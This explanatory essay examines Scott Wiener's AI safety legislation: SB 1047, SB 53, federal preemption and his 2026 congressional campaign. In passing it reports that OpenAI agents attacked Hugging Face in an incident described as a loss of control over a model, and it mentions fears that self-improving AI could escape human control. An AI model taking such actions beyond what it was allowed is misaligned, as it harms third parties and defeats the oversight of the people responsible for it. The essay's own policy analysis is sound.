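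At a hearing on August 10, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Late in the bill's passage, lawmakers had narrowed some reporting categories to cases of actual harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

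Mission Local reported that Wiener thought scuttling SB 1047 had been a mistake, though "mistake" is the reporter's word. Wiener said he believed the incident "would have been covered by SB 1047", and he said of the people who had called such risks science fiction, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong."

He was probably right about the reporting. SB 1047 required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. These included cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, as long as this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Annual audits might or might not have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

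On September 18 Newsom asked state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch, outside safety evaluators and reports on more kinds of loss of control, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The bill he had vetoed included both a kill switch and outside checks. CBS News noted in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) that his order did not itself require a kill switch.

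### What he wants now

Wiener had begun asking for more regulation before the breach. In February 2026 he was still recommending SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By about May, his campaign had declared in its platform that "transparency is not enough" and called for a federal regulatory body and minimum safety standards.

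In their September letter, Scott Wiener's office and his fellow legislators asked the leading companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development and let third parties verify it. Wiener did not support a complete pause, telling Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download countless open models.

After his election he told MIT Technology Review that he wanted a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America. At the Axios event in December he also called for a cap on the computing power used for AI research, development and training, and a block on recursive self-improvement. Lotz reports that he wanted companies to devote their computing to consumer products and safety research instead.

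| Demand in late 2026 | In the final SB 1047? | Does it conflict with what he refused in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yes | No |
| Kill switch | Yes, for models the developer controls | No |
| Strong federal regulator | No | Only if companies need its permission |
| Cap on computing for AI research and training | No | Yes |
| Block on recursive self-improvement | No | Yes |

A company that crossed SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations would have taken on safety duties but could have kept training, while a company that reached the cap would have to stop. Both the cap and the block would have the government decide what companies may train, which Wiener told the town hall he did not want. Lotz does not give a figure for the cap or explain how a regulator would distinguish forbidden self-improvement from engineers using AI to write ordinary code.

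He does not ask for automatic liability or lawsuits by the public in either of these reports, so he seems to have reversed only one of his three refusals. He has also kept half of the slogan from his August 2024 press release. Lotz notes that he campaigned for Congress on "common sense" guardrails, but neither Lotz nor Newsroom America reports him calling his new demands light-touch.

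## Why does he say states should act when Congress does not?

Wiener thinks Congress should regulate AI safety, but he doubts that it will, and he wants California to protect people in the meantime. He said so on the Lawfare podcast in August 2024, when Kevin Frazier asked what he would tell an AI developer in Iowa or Louisiana who objected to living under California's rules. According to the transcript, he answered that the subject should "absolutely" be handled at the federal level and that he would "love for Congress to get it together".

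Wiener gave two examples of how long a state might wait for Congress to act. California passed its own data privacy law in 2018 because there was no federal one. The same year, he wrote a state version of the national net neutrality rules after the Federal Communications Commission under President Trump repealed them. Six years later, Congress had still not passed a law on either subject. He credited Congress for its work on infrastructure and climate, but said its last major technology law dated from the 1990s.

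Wiener blames the tech industry for Congress's inaction, saying it had "incapacitated Congress" on privacy. This is plausible because a privacy law would restrict what tech companies do with people's data, but he offered no evidence for it on the podcast. His explanation fits net neutrality less well, because those rules mainly restrain internet providers. His campaign later presented them as a way to stop "telecom giants" from creating fast lanes for corporations. Whoever is to blame, Californians have no federal protection on either issue.

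### Why companies could not escape by moving

Opponents of the 2018 privacy law said it would drive the industry out of California, and Wiener often points out that it didn't. In an August 21 letter to him, OpenAI (2024) similarly warned that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener called this a "tired argument", as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*.

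The precedent gives Wiener's argument limited support. Companies stayed in California after it passed a privacy law, but that doesn't prove they would have stayed if they had also faced yearly audits and a shutdown requirement.

The bill's scope gives him a stronger argument. SB 1047 would have applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they had their headquarters or trained their models. Other state laws work the same way. A Michigan carmaker, for example, has to meet California's emissions rules for the cars it sells there, even if it has no office in the state. An AI developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would have kept all its duties under SB 1047 for as long as it offered its model to Californians.

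A company could have avoided the bill only by giving up its California customers too. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned in a letter quoted by OpenAI that companies might "simply not release models in California". But California was, by Wiener's count, the world's fifth-largest economy, and few companies would spend more than $100 million training a model and then refuse to sell it there.

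People outside California had a reason to dislike the bill, because it would in practice have set the rule for the whole country. A developer is unlikely to test one version of a model for Californians and sell an untested one to everyone else. Wiener replied that a developer in Iowa would almost certainly fall below the bill's $100 million threshold. That is true, but Iowans who used the large models would still have had no say over the rules. He gave a better answer a few minutes later, saying that Congress, where Iowa has votes, could overrule California.

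### What he conceded about preemption

Federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, so Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject by passing its own. A federal law can set a minimum and let states add stricter rules, or it can forbid states to have any rules of their own.

Frazier asked whether progress on a federal bill would persuade Wiener to slow down. Wiener said that if Congress passed an AI safety law "in a year or two years or five years" and chose to preempt state laws, "they can do that". He wouldn't wait for bills that members had merely introduced. He also accepted that federal law might already preempt some of SB 1047's provisions on national security, and said he was open to changing them.

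This was a concession about what Congress has the power to do. He did not say that he would welcome it.

### The case for leaving it to Washington

In OpenAI's letter, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation. He thought federal agencies should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they have the necessary expertise, and that states would spread scarce talent more thinly by hiring their own specialists. He also said clear federal rules would help the US keep its lead over China. He thought states could still deal with issues such as biased hiring, deepfakes and data centres.

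OpenAI had a good point about expertise, because a state attorney general's office is not the obvious place to judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The argument about China is weaker, because a strict federal law would slow American companies at least as much as an equally strict state law. That argument favours federal law only to the extent that complying with many different state laws is an extra burden.

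That burden depends on how the laws differ. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If another state required a report within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have, a company could satisfy both laws by reporting within 72 hours. It would face a serious problem only if one state required what another prohibited, although handling dozens of slightly different forms and definitions would still cost money. Wiener said in October 2026 that several other states had "copied and pasted" his law (Miller, 2026, *Two progressives, one congressional seat*). If so, state laws differ less than OpenAI feared.

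Some of California's members of Congress also opposed the bill. Eight of them urged Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". She sided with Fei-Fei Li, who thought the bill would hurt smaller developers. Brice noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat and might have had to run against her daughter Christine. Pelosi's objections, though, were much like those of Lofgren and other opponents who had no such rivalry with him.

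Wiener replied to the critics that California had often had to "fill the void left by Congressional inaction", and again cited data privacy and social media. OpenAI's letter somewhat supported his argument. The three federal bills the company endorsed in it would have given Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to computing for AI research, and paid for AI education, but as OpenAI described them, none would have required a company to test a model for dangers.

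The letter also relied on voluntary commitments and on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Wiener had told Frazier that the order was not binding and that Republicans had promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Playbook's *A State's Issue*. Wiener told the newsletter that protecting the public was "going to have to happen at the state level". Jerry McNerney, a state senator who had spent 16 years in Congress, agreed.

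### The moratorium and the executive order

Until 2025, Wiener had complained that Washington did too little. That year the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget package. Congress dropped the moratorium from the final package, but some Republicans tried to revive it, and Trump issued an executive order that tied federal broadband funding to states' AI laws. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but states may hesitate to pass them if they could lose funding.

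Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* reported that Wiener called both efforts "shameful" in February 2026 at State of the Net, a technology policy conference in Washington. He said the proposed preemption was "so ham-handed" that it would have blocked state laws against deepfake revenge porn, although he didn't think that was the aim. He was angrier that Congress would refuse to do anything about AI while telling the states "you're not allowed to do anything about it either", which he called absurd and "actually outrageous".

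His opposition to the moratorium is consistent with what he said in 2024. He had accepted that Congress could replace California's law with a federal one, but the moratorium included no replacement. It also went well beyond what OpenAI had asked for in its letter, which left deepfakes to the states. A ten-year moratorium is much harder to defend than a short one as a way to give Congress time to write a national law, especially for a technology that changes this fast.

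In the same speech, Wiener said that SB 53 would make a "good national standard", but that this "doesn't mean it'll be the only AI safety standard". He said AI was not "frozen in amber". He may have meant that states should be free to go further than a federal version of SB 53, or only that Congress would have to keep updating it.

Events that summer supported his case for letting states act. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because nobody had died or been injured. If Congress had copied the law in February and barred states from adding to it, the same gap would have existed across the country, and California could not have closed it.

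### Connie Chan and the $3 million

Wiener took the argument into his campaign for Congress. *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) promised to "block Big Tech's preemption gambit" and defend the states' right to govern "when Washington won't". The document overstates his case in places. It claims that Congress has done "absolutely nothing" to govern AI, but later credits it with a narrow law on deepfakes. It also gives the California legislature's vote for SB 1047 as 32–1, but that was only the state Senate's first vote, and the later votes were much closer.

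Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan, also wanted to regulate AI, so they argued mostly about which of them voters could trust to do it. At a televised debate on October 1, both rejected Trump's suggestion that AI companies should regulate themselves. Wiener then told Chan that it was easy to "armchair quarterback" AI safety regulation "when you've never lifted a finger" for it. She cited a 2024 San Francisco law that bans landlords from using AI to set rents. But Miller pointed out that Chan's former boss, Aaron Peskin, had written the law, and that it had not led to any enforcement by August 2026.

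The money behind Wiener gave Chan a stronger line of attack. Newsroom America reported that he had more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and gets much of its funding from Anthropic. Zhou (2026) wrote of "another" $3 million in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, so the total may have been higher. Newsroom America describes the money as a contribution to his campaign, but federal law limits direct donations to a few thousand dollars, so the group almost certainly spent it independently on his behalf.

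In *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*, Zhou (2026) reports that Chan asked Wiener at a second debate on October 13 how voters could trust him to regulate AI "with integrity, and not just placate the industry". Wiener said he was the "only candidate" who had regulated it. Newsroom America reported that after the election he told MIT Technology Review that Public First had backed him for his record, saying he was the first American lawmaker to get AI regulation passed.

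That boast is too broad, since San Francisco banned rent-setting software before SB 53, but he can claim the first law on the safety of frontier models. He published his first AI outline in 2023, so money spent in 2026 can't explain why he took up the subject.

But Chan was asking about the future, which we can't settle from the dates. Anthropic is not a neutral supporter of regulation. In the summer of 2024 it asked Wiener to weaken parts of SB 1047, and he made several of the changes it wanted. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener used to dismiss the idea that big companies were using the bill to hold back competitors by pointing out that Google and Meta opposed it, but that reply doesn't work for Anthropic.

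So far there is little sign that he is treating Anthropic leniently. The report that alarmed him in November was about Anthropic's research, and the block he now wants on self-improving AI would restrict that work. But a block could also help Anthropic if it stopped rivals from catching up. Calling for a block is also much easier for a politician than passing one, so his votes in Congress will be better evidence than either candidate's speeches.

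### Does he still want a federal law?

At the Axios event in December, Wiener called for "very strong action" on AI within the new Congress's first 100 days, Lotz reported. Those days run from January 3 to April 12, 2027. He had hoped the old Congress would act before the end of 2026, but by November he could see that it wouldn't.

He also told MIT Technology Review that he would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats created one. Such a committee could bring together work now spread across several House committees. It would be less useful for meeting his deadline, because select committees usually investigate and recommend, while permanent committees write the bills.

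Wiener will also have limited power as a new member. In *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, Pho (2026) wrote that the Democratic majority looked ready to regulate AI, but that it was unclear how much influence a freshman would have. A bill would also have to pass the Senate and get either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Wiener called himself only "cautiously optimistic", citing Congress's poor record on technology. He pointed to a proposal by Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, as a model for the regulator he wants.

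He still opposes broad federal preemption because he thinks states serve as laboratories for new policies. In 2024, he argued instead that California had to act because Congress had not. Unlike that argument, the laboratory argument would still apply after Congress passed a good law.

| What Congress might do | Wiener's position |
|---|---|
| Ban state AI laws and pass no federal rules | Opposes it, and calls it "outrageous" |
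| Set national rules that states can add to | Fits everything he has said |
| Pass strong safety rules that replace state laws on the same risks | Said in 2024 that Congress could do this; has not clearly said whether he would support it |
| Pass safety rules and override state AI laws of every kind | Opposes broad preemption |

He can hold both views if he wants a federal minimum, which would give Californians the national protection he asked for in 2024 and still let states experiment with stricter rules. His platform proposes such a minimum for social media, calling for a "national floor" for protecting children.

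The argument that states can experiment is harder to reconcile with how urgent he now thinks the danger is. A state can try out a rule on incident reports and learn from its mistakes. But if self-improving AI could escape human control, as he fears, blocking the research in California alone would not be a useful experiment, because a company could do it elsewhere or the danger could come from another country. That risk calls for at least a federal law, and probably an international agreement as well. State laws would still help as a backup if Congress wrote a weak law or a later president stopped enforcing it.

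In Congress, he may well have to decide whether to support a strong federal law that replaces state laws such as SB 53. Companies that want one set of rules could offer to accept such a law. His concession to Frazier suggests that he could accept that trade, but his remarks about laboratories suggest that he would resist it. The word "broad" leaves him room to accept preemption limited to frontier safety, provided that states keep their other laws, including those on deepfakes and hiring.
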